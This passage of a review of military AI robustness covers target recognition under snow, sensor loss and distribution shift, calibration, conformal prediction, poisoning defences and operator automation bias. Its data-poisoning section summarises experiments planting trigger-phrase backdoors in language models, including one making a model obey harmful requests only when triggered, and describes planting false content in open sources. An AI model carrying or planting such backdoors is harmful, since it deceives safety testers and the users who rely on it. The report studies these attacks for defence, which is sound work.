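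The same study warns that training on military pictures can make a model less robust. One model's accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0% after the researchers retrained its last layer on 16 pictures of each type. Its robustness to snow, measured as average accuracy across all amounts of snow divided by accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying robustness by accuracy on clear pictures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30% before retraining and 32% after. The retrained model is therefore no worse in snow on average. It is much better in clear weather but loses that lead as the snow gets heavier, so a test in clear weather overstates the benefit of retraining.

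In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues had the model that had scored 81% classify 289 vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine, using only broad categories such as truck or self-propelled artillery. Accuracy was 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, and they attribute the variation to video quality. An average across the three videos would depend mostly on how many vehicles came from each. The model may also have seen some of these public videos, or the public pictures in the earlier test, during its original training, which would inflate its scores.

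### Wrong labels

Labelling radar pictures takes expert knowledge, and labels for enemy vehicles are hard to verify. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, deliberately mislabelled part of the MSTAR training data and then tested networks on correctly labelled pictures. They either replaced labels with those of any other vehicle at random or swapped labels only between similar vehicles, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks. The table compares ordinary training with early-learning regularisation (ELR), which uses networks' tendency to learn correct labels before memorising wrong ones.

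| Share of wrong labels | Random errors, ordinary training | Random errors, ELR | Similar vehicles swapped, ordinary training | Similar vehicles swapped, ELR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.4% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 77.9% | 96.4% | 76.9% | 76.0% |

ELR repaired almost all the damage from random labeling errors, but it did worse than ordinary training when the errors followed a pattern, probably because the network learns consistent mistakes early, along with the correct labels. Patterned errors are more realistic, since real annotators would confuse two tanks more often than a tank and a bulldozer.

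Fu and colleagues tested the effect of label errors combined with unfamiliar targets. They trained networks on data with 30% random label errors, then tested them on versions of the T-72 and of the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, that were not in the training data. Ordinary training gave 58% accuracy, while their own method, which also uses the physical properties of the radar echo, gave 82%.

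Fu and colleagues could measure this because their test labels were correct. If the same annotators had also mislabelled 20% of the test pictures, a perfect model would have scored 80%, and a model that had learned the annotators' mistakes could have scored higher.

### Detection with one sensor lost

Infrared and visible-light cameras can each detect objects that the other misses. *Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis* (2026) compares separate infrared and visible-light detectors on 40 video sequences of small drones. The average detection rate was 91.8% with infrared, 44.2% with visible light and 94.2% with both. The visible-light detector found nothing in 11 sequences, mostly because of darkness. Infrared failed when the drone flew in front of something equally warm, such as buildings heated by the midday sun. Adding visible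 light to infrared improves detection only slightly on average, but a lot in such cases.

Many newer detectors take an infrared and a visible-light picture together and merge them inside the network. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested such detectors with one of the two pictures removed. The tests used LLVIP, a dataset of pedestrians filmed mostly at night, and M³FD, which contains people, vehicles and traffic lights. The scores are strict mAP.

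| Dataset and detector | Both pictures | Infrared only | Visible only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVIP, DAMS-DETR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 15.0 |
| LLVIP, Scarf-DETR | 69.6 | 69.3 | 55.5 |
| M³FD, DAMS-DETR | 52.9 | 26.9 | 46.6 |
| M³FD, Scarf-DETR | 54.4 | 41.0 | 51.4 |

On LLVIP, DAMS-DETR made almost no use of visible light, but its score with both pictures does not show this. The visible pictures clearly contained useful information, since Yang and colleagues' detector, Scarf-DETR, scored 55.5 with them alone. Much of the difference comes from training. Yang and colleagues split some of the training pairs so that the detector had to learn from single pictures. On a third dataset, FLIR, this raised the same detector's visible-only score from 18.5 to 37.5 without lowering its score with both pictures.

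Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection*, randomly removed either the infrared or the visible-light image from every pair. On an aligned version of FLIR, the mAP50 of an existing detector, CAFF-DINO, fell from 85.5 to 42.8, while that of their own design, FlexibleFusion, fell from 87.0 to 76.0. It might work just as well to train a separate detector for each camera and, when one camera fails, switch to the detector for the other. The paper lists a plain detector that scores 80.6 when trained on infrared alone and 70.9 when trained on visible light alone, so switching between the two would average about 76.

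Merging images from two cameras can slightly lower a detector's score even when both cameras work. Zhao and colleagues report that Faster R-CNN, an older detector, scored 74.4 on the FLIR dataset with infrared images alone and 73.1 with both types of image.

Detectors for self-driving cars, which combine cameras with a laser scanner (lidar), also rely heavily on one sensor. The detector in *MambaFusion* (2026) kept 85% of its mAP without its cameras but only 67% without its lidar, even though it had been trained with sensors missing. Some older designs stop working altogether when a sensor is lost, according to *CrossRay3D* (2025). Complete failure may be safer for an operator, who will notice an empty screen sooner than a poor detection.

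A sensor that still sends bad data is a different problem, because the software may not detect the fault. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the scores of leading camera-lidar systems by 5 to 16 points on a measure of how well they label a whole scene. A model that estimated the reliability of its camera data and gave them less weight lost only 1.2 points when a sensor failed.

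Losses were much smaller in other tests. In *ReDiffNet* (2026), the mAP50 of a system that detects vehicles in overhead drone pictures fell from 85.2 to 82.8 when the researchers darkened the visible-light pictures to 30% of their brightness. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports little change when one of two cameras was blurred. In both tests the damage was fairly mild and affected only one camera, so the results are weak evidence of how the systems would perform in smoke that obscures both.

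### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models can answer questions about pictures. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tests one on GQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs. Accuracy was 59.3% with the mildest blur and 55.3% with the strongest. Random noise made little difference, and accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.5% as overexposure increased. Overexposure is unlikely to help the model, so differences of about four points, including the drop with blur, may be partly chance.

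These results do not carry over to military images, in which a few pixels can separate a launcher from a fuel truck. *RemoteShield* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested language models for satellite and aerial images under realistic disturbances. It adds that such models in general may change their answer when a user rephrases the question, a weakness that conventional classifiers do not have. The work has barely started for military radar. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (May 2026) describes question answering on MSTAR as new to its authors' knowledge. A tester could easily repeat Shaya's test on such a model by blanking out the vehicle, asking what it is, and counting how often the model still names one.

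### Checking the input

Since accuracy can fall this far without any visible sign, software should check the input before anyone uses the result. The easiest checks use metadata to reject a picture that is too old, has no recorded location or was taken from an angle that the library does not cover.

Image-quality scores measure the picture, not the model's accuracy on it. A simple sharpness score, for example, measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Blur smooths these changes and lowers the score. Snowflakes add edges, so they can raise the score even as the model's accuracy falls sharply. Engineers therefore need to test a quality score against the errors of the model it is used with.

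Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare each new picture with the training data. One kind uses the list of numbers that the network computes for each picture, and flags a new picture if its list is far from all those stored from training. Another kind uses a second network trained to compress and rebuild pictures. This network rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large rebuilding error is a warning. The review by Gopinath and colleagues also lists detectors based on certainty scores and on which parts of the network become active. Some detectors take less than a millisecond, while others slow the system down considerably.

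In several studies in that review, networks stayed confident on unfamiliar data, so a separate detector is needed. But these detectors can miss unfamiliar data too. If a radar network mostly encodes the grass, a detector that uses the network's numbers may fail to flag a new type of vehicle on familiar grass. A model may also handle a new landscape well, so a flag does not mean that its answer is wrong. For this reason, one group in the review monitors whether the system is about to break a safety rule instead of relying only on unfamiliarity.

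Some systems combine several quality measures into one score. In an experiment that Gopinath and colleagues describe, such a score fell as prediction error rose, with a correlation of −0.95. However, the experimenters had added the noise themselves, so the result does not show that the score would track faults nobody had planned for.

### Calibrated confidence

A model's confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated. Engineers check this by grouping detections in test pictures by score and comparing each group's average score with its accuracy. If 200 detections have scores around 0.90 and only 150 are correct, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points in that range.

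A common repair, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the software converts them into probabilities. With two possible labels and a constant of 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. Engineers choose the constant that best matches scores to accuracy on labelled pictures kept out of training. The order of the labels stays the same, so the top label for each vehicle doesn't change, only its score.

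Calibration also works only for data like the pictures used to calibrate the model. Shaya's networks were right 96.8% of the time in their training scenes, so well-calibrated confidence scores there would average about 0.97. If the scores stayed that high in the new scenes, where accuracy was 22.8%, they would be 74 percentage points too high. They would probably fall somewhat, but the calibration procedure doesn't ensure that they fall by the right amount.

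### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. The procedure works with any model:

1. Set aside n labelled pictures that the model has not trained on, and choose an acceptable error rate α.
2. For each picture, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means the model did badly.
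3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new picture, put every label into the set whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose n is 99 and α is 10%. Then k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new picture, the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to a launcher, 0.25 to a fuel truck, 0.10 to a crane and 0.05 to a bus. Only the first two are at least 0.15, so the operator sees "launcher or fuel truck".

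The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. If the new picture comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls within the first 90 is therefore 90%, and in those cases the true label is in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model gives large sets, and a useless one gives sets with nearly every label.

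The 90% is an average over all pictures, so it can hide a serious failure on a rare type of vehicle. If 95% of vehicles are trucks and 5% are launchers, sets that contain the true label for 94% of trucks and only 14% of launchers still meet the guarantee. Engineers can fix this by calculating a separate q for each type of vehicle, but they then need at least 9 pictures of each type to guarantee 90%, 19 to guarantee 95% and 99 to guarantee 99%. Stein and colleagues had 10 validation pictures of each vehicle, so they could have guaranteed 90% for each type but not 95%.

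Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new scores no longer fall evenly across the 100 places in the ranking. In the example, the true label got a probability below 0.15 in about one calibration picture in ten. Suppose the unit moves to a new landscape and this now happens in half of all pictures. Half of the new scores then fall in the last ten places. The software still uses 0.15 as the limit, so its sets contain the true label only 50% of the time, although the screen still shows 90%.

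Larger sets might warn the operator of a shift, but not if the model gives a high probability to the wrong label, because the set then contains only that label. The set also cannot contain a vehicle that is missing from the model's list. Statisticians have developed versions of the method that give more weight to calibration pictures resembling those in the field. These versions require knowing how much more common each kind of picture has become, and they cannot help with camouflage that appears in no calibration picture.

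### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Software can abstain, which means it gives no answer and passes the case to a person. It might abstain when the confidence score is low, when the conformal set has more than one label, or when a check flags the case. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pictures of vehicles. It is right on 96% of the 800 with high confidence scores and 60% of the 200 with low scores, or about 89% overall. If it abstains on the low-scoring pictures, 96% of its remaining answers are right, and an analyst has 200 pictures to examine.

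Passing degraded images from the model to an analyst helps only if the analyst can do better with them. *Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that switches its AI off in fog and returns control to the driver. But the driver has to look through the same fog. Similarly, an analyst who gets a blurred picture needs something the model lacked, such as a second sensor, an earlier picture or permission to wait.

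Shaya proposes an abstention rule that needs only the angle of the picture. The software would find the nearest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the picture to an analyst if the gap is large. If the software checks only the vehicle that the network named, the rule will miss most of the errors in Shaya's last experiment, because in nearly all of them the network named a vehicle with no such gap. If it checks all 40 vehicles, it will send the analyst every picture taken from an angle where any vehicle has a large gap, including the many that the network got right. The rule also cannot detect a vehicle that is not in the library at all.

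The largest practical problem for any check is that most inputs are good. Take a check that catches 95% of bad inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are bad:

| | Bad inputs | Good inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags (16%) are correct, and the rest are false alarms. An analyst spending one minute on each flag would need almost ten hours to check them all. Finding out whether operators keep checking carefully under such conditions requires experiments on people.

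The check itself is reasonably good, since only 5 of the 9,410 inputs it passes are faulty. The share of its flags that are right, 16% here, depends on how many inputs are faulty. If jamming spoiled 2,000 of the 10,000 inputs, the same check would raise 2,300 flags, and 83% of them would be right. A supplier that tests the check on equal numbers of good and faulty inputs will find that 95% of flags are right, and a buyer may mistakenly expect the same in use.

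If 1% of inputs are bad, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% for half the flags to be right. They could instead run a second check with the same performance on the 590 flagged inputs. If its errors were independent of the first check's, about 115 flags would remain and 90 of them would be right, but the errors of two checks on the same picture are rarely independent.

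### Enemies who choose the input

In most of these tests, the experimenters chose the damage in advance or applied it at random, whereas an enemy can choose the damage that lowers performance most. When Yang and colleagues removed the infrared image from half of the LLVIP pairs and the visible image from the other half, DAMS-DETR scored 42.8. An enemy who knew the detector would disable only the infrared camera, and the score would be 15.0. Radar recognition has to withstand both jamming and adversarial interference, as the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) points out, but a high MSTAR score is no evidence that it can.

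An enemy can also adapt. Stein and colleagues improved their detector against camouflage that they could imitate, which gives an enemy a reason to use other kinds. MSTAR and many of the tested models are public, so an enemy can practise on them. An enemy can also exploit the automatic checks. Using smoke to raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%, for example, would add almost 1,500 flags per 10,000 inputs and make the few that mattered harder to find.

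Alblas and colleagues argue more generally that the range of possible pictures is practically unlimited, while every test set is finite. Random testing can still support a claim about the average error rate. If a model makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, its error rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.3%. Errors by chance are then unlikely, but an enemy who finds one picture that the model gets wrong can show it to the model repeatedly.

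## Research on deliberate corruption of data and on provenance

An enemy can corrupt data months before a system uses them, when engineers collect training examples or clerks file reports. Data poisoning usually means altering training data so that a model learns something false. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for an Israeli security think tank, also applies the term to false material planted in sources that a system consults after training.

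### Where false data can enter

Developers of machine learning systems copy text and pictures from the public web, hire contractors to label them, and often start from a model that another company has trained. Anyone who can influence one of these steps can add false examples or change labels. This may make the model worse in general, but an attacker usually gains more from a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a visual mark.

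Intelligence staff also read news sites, social media and reference works, or have software summarise them. An enemy can plant a false report in these sources just by publishing it. Hershkovitz describes the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that has placed manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect that content for training, or a chatbot may retrieve it to answer a question, and the analyst who reads the answer may never see the original article.

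Stored records, such as target files and maps, are harder to reach because the attacker needs permission to change them or has to deceive somebody who has it.

### Chosen errors and random errors

Suppose a target database has 10,000 entries and careless typing has made 1% of them wrong. An auditor who checks 200 entries at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 100 errors. If an enemy instead alters three entries that matter to an operation it expects, the same audit has only a 6% chance of including any of them. Even then, the auditor may not notice anything wrong, because the enemy gave the false entry a plausible position and a recent date.

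Backdoors are hard to find by testing. Suppose a model finds 95% of launchers in test pictures, but a backdoor makes it miss any launcher with a certain mark. The model still scores 95% if no test picture shows the mark, so the backdoor could go unnoticed until the enemy paints the mark on every launcher on the first day of a war and the model finds none of them. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and points out that it leaves defenders unsure whether any model is clean.

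This casts doubt on the advice in *AI Data Security* (2025) about telling an attack from ordinary distribution shift. The guidance, which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and partners in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, suggests that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be distribution shift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But a dormant backdoor causes no change until somebody uses the trigger, and a patient attacker can add false data slowly. Abrupt changes can also be innocent, and the guidance itself gives a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres as an example of distribution shift.

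### Poisoning experiments on language models

Earlier experiments mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by poisoning 0.1% of their training data. At that rate, an attacker poisoning a training set of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

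Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer poisoned documents are enough. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and random gibberish. The aim was to produce a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then writes gibberish.

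The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

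In a second set of tests, the researchers took a half-trained public model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on clean data alone, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

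They also tested fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor made the model obey harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Without the trigger, the model still refused them, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

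Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic fine-tuning, and they say earlier findings on this are inconclusive. The behaviours they planted were also simple. A summary that left out a single air defence unit would be much more dangerous than one that turned into gibberish, which an operator would notice. The experiments do not show how many documents it would take to plant such an omission, or whether the number stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

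Other experiments suggest that small amounts of false data can have subtler effects. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a language model treat chosen words as negative. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 study on warfarin, a blood thinner, in which small, targeted changes to medical data misdirected a clinical model.

### Closed military datasets

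The experimenters inserted the documents themselves, so the results do not show that an enemy could poison a closed military dataset with 250 files. Inserting them is the hardest step for an enemy if the data are kept off the public web. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary might infiltrate those contractors, but add that researchers have studied this route less.

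The experiments show that a dataset is not safe just because it is large. The NSA guidance, published five months earlier, suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on this approach, at least for backdoors in language models. Training on clean data afterwards seems more promising than mixing more clean data into the original dataset.

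Many military datasets are small. TNO trained a detector to recognise 15 types of vehicle using 24 pictures of each, or 360 in all. One analyst could inspect them in six hours at a minute each, while reading 260 billion tokens would take a person about 1,500 years without sleep. But each false picture has more influence in such a small set, and the figure of 250 documents doesn't indicate how many pictures an attacker would need.

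An army can't fully close a dataset about its enemy, because its pictures of enemy vehicles show what the enemy left in view, perhaps on purpose. Many closed systems also start from a public model, and securing the military data doesn't remove a backdoor already in that model. The NSA and its partners advise buyers to have the developer certify that its training data contained no known compromised data. This certification is worth requesting, but it covers only poisoning that somebody has already discovered.

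According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), the only way to fix a model that contains planted content is to retrain it completely. This claim is too strong for simple backdoors, since training on clean data weakened the backdoor that switched languages. It may be closer to the truth when a model has absorbed a slanted account of a conflict from thousands of articles. The article is right that detectors of fake images and video, which the Pentagon has been buying, do not address planted content in models.

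### Data corruption as a military strategy

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that corrupting an enemy's data could become a military strategy now that AI systems analyse so much of it. They note that the US military has used Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and that Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision support systems for work ranging from logistics to cyber operations. An enemy that corrupts the data behind these systems could influence many decisions at once.

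An enemy's ability to corrupt data depends first on access. Hershkovitz argues that an attacker may not need to break into a classified system, because it can place false material where future systems are likely to collect it. This is convincing for language models that learn from the web, but much less so for a radar classifier trained on an air force's own recordings. To change one target file, an enemy must be able to write to the database that holds it, and must do so before the file is used.

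*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) covers a reported data breach of Cloud One, the US Air Force's cloud-computing platform. An intruder who can copy files cannot necessarily alter them, so a breach is not evidence that anyone corrupted the data.

There is little public evidence that data poisoning has been used against military systems. All four of Hershkovitz's main cases are civilian, and two of them are demonstrations by researchers. The Pravda network is the closest to a military operation, but evidence that it planted content does not show that it changed an intelligence assessment. Breaking Defense quotes Jennifer Swanson, speaking as the US Army's software acquisition chief, as saying "I don't think our data is poisoned now", although she considered any commercial language model that learns from the internet to be poisoned already. Her main concern was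 the algorithms that will inform battlefield decisions.

There is better evidence that armed forces are thinking about deception. Defense One (2025) reports that a Chinese air force drone regiment added decoys to its target-finding drills in 2023, and that the Chinese military's newspaper has warned commanders about bias in training data. Both are defensive measures, and decoys corrupt live inputs, not stored data. In the United States, the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses poisoning both as an American option and as a threat to American surveillance and targeting models. An Atlantic Council study of how adversaries might counter NATO's AI relied on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, which can identify plausible attacks but cannot show that they have happened.

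International law may do little to prevent deliberate data corruption. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* examines whether a US operation to corrupt Chinese AI data would break the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It finds that the intended outcome matters more under this rule than the act of corruption, for instance whether the US means to dictate a Chinese policy.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attacker would keep quiet, and a victim who found out would have good reasons to do the same. But an attacker also has reasons to prefer other methods, such as jammers or decoys, because it can often see whether they worked. It usually can't test a backdoor on the enemy's own model, and the enemy may retrain the model before the war starts. Bresnick and Probasco's argument therefore seems sound as a warning and best supported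 for open sources.

An attacker might also succeed while corrupting little data. In Wavell Room's *Trust in AI for Operations*, Ben Fawcett, a former Royal Navy officer who works for a company that sells AI robustness tools, argues that such attacks aim to break users' trust, so that they doubt even correct outputs. If so, a believable rumour of poisoning might be enough, and an attacker could spread one without access to the system or its data.

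### Hashes and digital signatures

The technical defences are easiest to understand through the example of a single file. Suppose an army survey team inspects a bridge on 3 March, photographs it and reports that it can carry tanks. The report goes to headquarters, which stores it and later uses it to plan a route.

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one pixel of a photograph produces a completely different code, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same code. Headquarters can recalculate a file's hash and compare it with the original hash. A match shows that the file has not changed since the original hash was calculated, unless an intruder could have replaced both the file and the stored hash.

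Hashes work well against one cheap attack on public datasets. Some of these datasets are lists of web addresses, and when a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users download. NSA and its partners estimate that controlling enough of a dataset to corrupt it this way costs roughly $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. If the person who compiled the list attached a hash of each original file, the user's software can discard any file that no longer matches. Hashes cannot protect datasets that a program gathers by crawling the web, because there is no trusted original to compare with.

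A digital signature adds the sender's identity:

1. The team's device calculates the hash of the report.
2. It combines the hash with a secret key that only the team holds. The result is the signature.
3. Headquarters checks the signature against the report with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures.

A valid signature shows that someone with the team's key signed exactly this report. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original version of a dataset and having each person who revises it sign the revision. They also recommend signature methods that should withstand future quantum computers.

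The report about the bridge can be false or misleading in many ways, and the signature exposes only some of them:

| What happened | Signature | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the report on its way to headquarters | Invalid | The signature check |
| An outsider sent a report in the team's name | Invalid | The signature check |
| An intruder stole the team's key and used it | Valid | The team's own list of the reports it sent |
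| An enemy resent an old report | Valid | A signed date or serial number |
| The team measured the bridge wrongly, or lied | Valid | A second inspection |
| A flood damaged the bridge on 10 March | Valid | A newer picture |

The case in the last row is probably the most common in practice. A signature stays valid when the facts change, so an outdated record, such as the one behind the strike on Minab in Iran, can still have a valid signature. If an interface marks every signed record with a green tick, operators may assume the record is true when the tick shows only that it is unaltered.

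### Signed metadata, logs and access control

Metadata are details about the data, such as the time, place and camera. If they are stored in a separate file, an attacker can pair a genuine photograph of one bridge with the genuine metadata of another. To prevent this, the device signs the photograph and its metadata together, so that changing either makes the signature invalid. Content credentials, a system for marking media files, work this way. They prove that the signer claimed this time and place for this picture, but if an enemy was spoofing the satellite navigation, the device will have signed the wrong place. The NSA guidance warns that such metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true".

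A provenance log also records everything that people and programs later do to the data. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed database that users can add to but not change. In a common design, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the next one, and hiding the change would require rewriting every later entry. If an engineer crops the bridge photograph for a training set, the cropped version becomes a new entry and the original stays. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers stop the run and audit the data.

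A provenance log shows what happened to the data, as far as people and programs recorded it, but not whether the data is true. It is most useful after someone discovers that a source lied. If the army learns that an informant worked for the enemy, it can use the log to find every record and model that used his reports. Without a log, it may have to distrust all its records and models.

Access control limits who can read or change the data. It does not verify the content, but it reduces the number of people who could have corrupted it and, together with the log, shows which account made a change. NSA and its partners recommend a "zero trust" design, in which no user or device gets access merely for being inside the network. According to Bernstein, experts regard zero trust as a changing goal rather than a finished state. It also gives little protection against a clerk who is authorised to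 enter reports and enters a false one.

### Screening and comparison with other sources

Before training, screening software can flag suspicious examples, such as those that differ statistically from the rest, labels that don't match the picture and near-duplicates. If it flags nothing, the dataset may still contain corrupted examples that the software can't recognise. The NSA and its partners call filtering web-scale data a "best-effort endeavor" and admit that some edits look valid to human reviewers but still affect a model.

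Imperfect screening can still help, because developers can delete the examples it flags. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 260 million clean ones, and a screen catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the clean ones. No staff could review 2.6 million false alarms, but developers could delete them and lose only 1% of the text. The 25 poisoned documents that remain are far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An attacker who expected this screen could plant 2,500 documents instead, though that would be more work and easier to notice. The screen would also probably catch less than 90% of documents designed to look ordinary.

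Deleting flagged examples is riskier when a military dataset is small, because the most unusual picture may be either a planted one or the only picture of the enemy's newest vehicle.

Engineers can also change how the model trains, so that a few bad examples have less influence. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) says a mix of such measures is likely to work much better than any one alone, but warns that they can reduce the model's performance. NSA and its partners also suggest combining several models, since poisoning may affect only some of them. This works only if the models did not all learn from the same poisoned data.

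Of these defences, only comparison with independent sources checks whether the content matches reality. The trust methods for drone networks make this comparison with live sensors. For the bridge, headquarters could look for a recent satellite picture or ask a second team. As with fusion, agreement between sources is weaker evidence if they may share an error.

For data from the web, the NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This makes an attack harder for a lone attacker, but not much harder for a state that already runs a large network of sites. Websites that all copied one article should count as a single source, but most pages have no provenance information that would reveal the copying.

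A person who checks an AI system's output may be misled by the same corrupted data. Hershkovitz points out that analysts and AI systems now draw on many of the same resources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. An analyst who doubts an AI summary and checks Wikipedia may find the same planted claim there and take it as confirmation.

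## Experiments on whether operators notice bad data

An operator who has to approve a proposal can catch an error only if there is some visible sign of it. Experimenters study this by giving people a task and an automated aid, making some of the aid's advice wrong, and counting how often people follow it. Accepting wrong advice without enough checking is called automation bias, and rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement is called algorithm aversion.

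A study has to count accepted wrong proposals separately from rejected right ones. Suppose an aid makes 100 proposals and 90 are right. An officer accepts 80 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones. Counting the 3 wrong ones rejected, that makes 83 correct decisions. With a new display, the officer accepts 88 right ones and 9 wrong ones. Correct decisions rise to 89, but only because the officer now accepts nearly everything from an aid that is usually right, and more wrong proposals are accepted too. If the officer instead accepts 84 right ones and 3 wrong ones, reliance has become more appropriate, because both kinds of mistake have decreased.

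### Confidence displays for pilots and soldiers

An early test of a changing confidence display involved aircraft icing rather than targets. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw its confidence change during the flight. The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work.

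A changing confidence figure can show a pilot which advice to doubt, while an overall figure applies equally to all of it. The changing figure helps only if it falls when the advice gets worse, and calibrating a model on familiar pictures does not ensure this in a new landscape. A detection model's confidence also stays the same as a picture gets older, because the model scores only the picture. The pilots could also feel whether the aircraft was responding, whereas an officer approving a strike gets no such feedback until afterwards.

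The form of the advice also matters. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the situation, and nine had a command display, which recommends an action. Accurate information helped with either display. With inaccurate information, pilots did worse than those who had no aid, particularly with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A system that proposes a strike resembles a command display, while "possible launcher, last seen four minutes ago" is closer to a status display. Groups of nine are too small to estimate how much safer the status display would be.

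In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested whether telling people the reliability of a combat identification aid helps them rely on it appropriately. A soldier's aid sends a signal to a target and reports "friend" if a working transponder answers. Otherwise it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In the experiment, 24 people decided whether to shoot in a simulation. The aid's reliability varied, and half of the participants were told what it was. Those participants adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. Telling operators an aid's overall reliability can therefore improve how they rely on it when missing data make its answer ambiguous, at least if the reliability has been measured correctly.

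### Wrong advice about aircraft

The largest experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

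People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as aversion among beginners, overconfidence among people with a little knowledge, and better judgement among those with more. They may be right, but the percentages combine changes made after right and wrong advice, so the 16% rate could mean that the most knowledgeable people picked out the good advice or that they were reluctant to change their answers at all.

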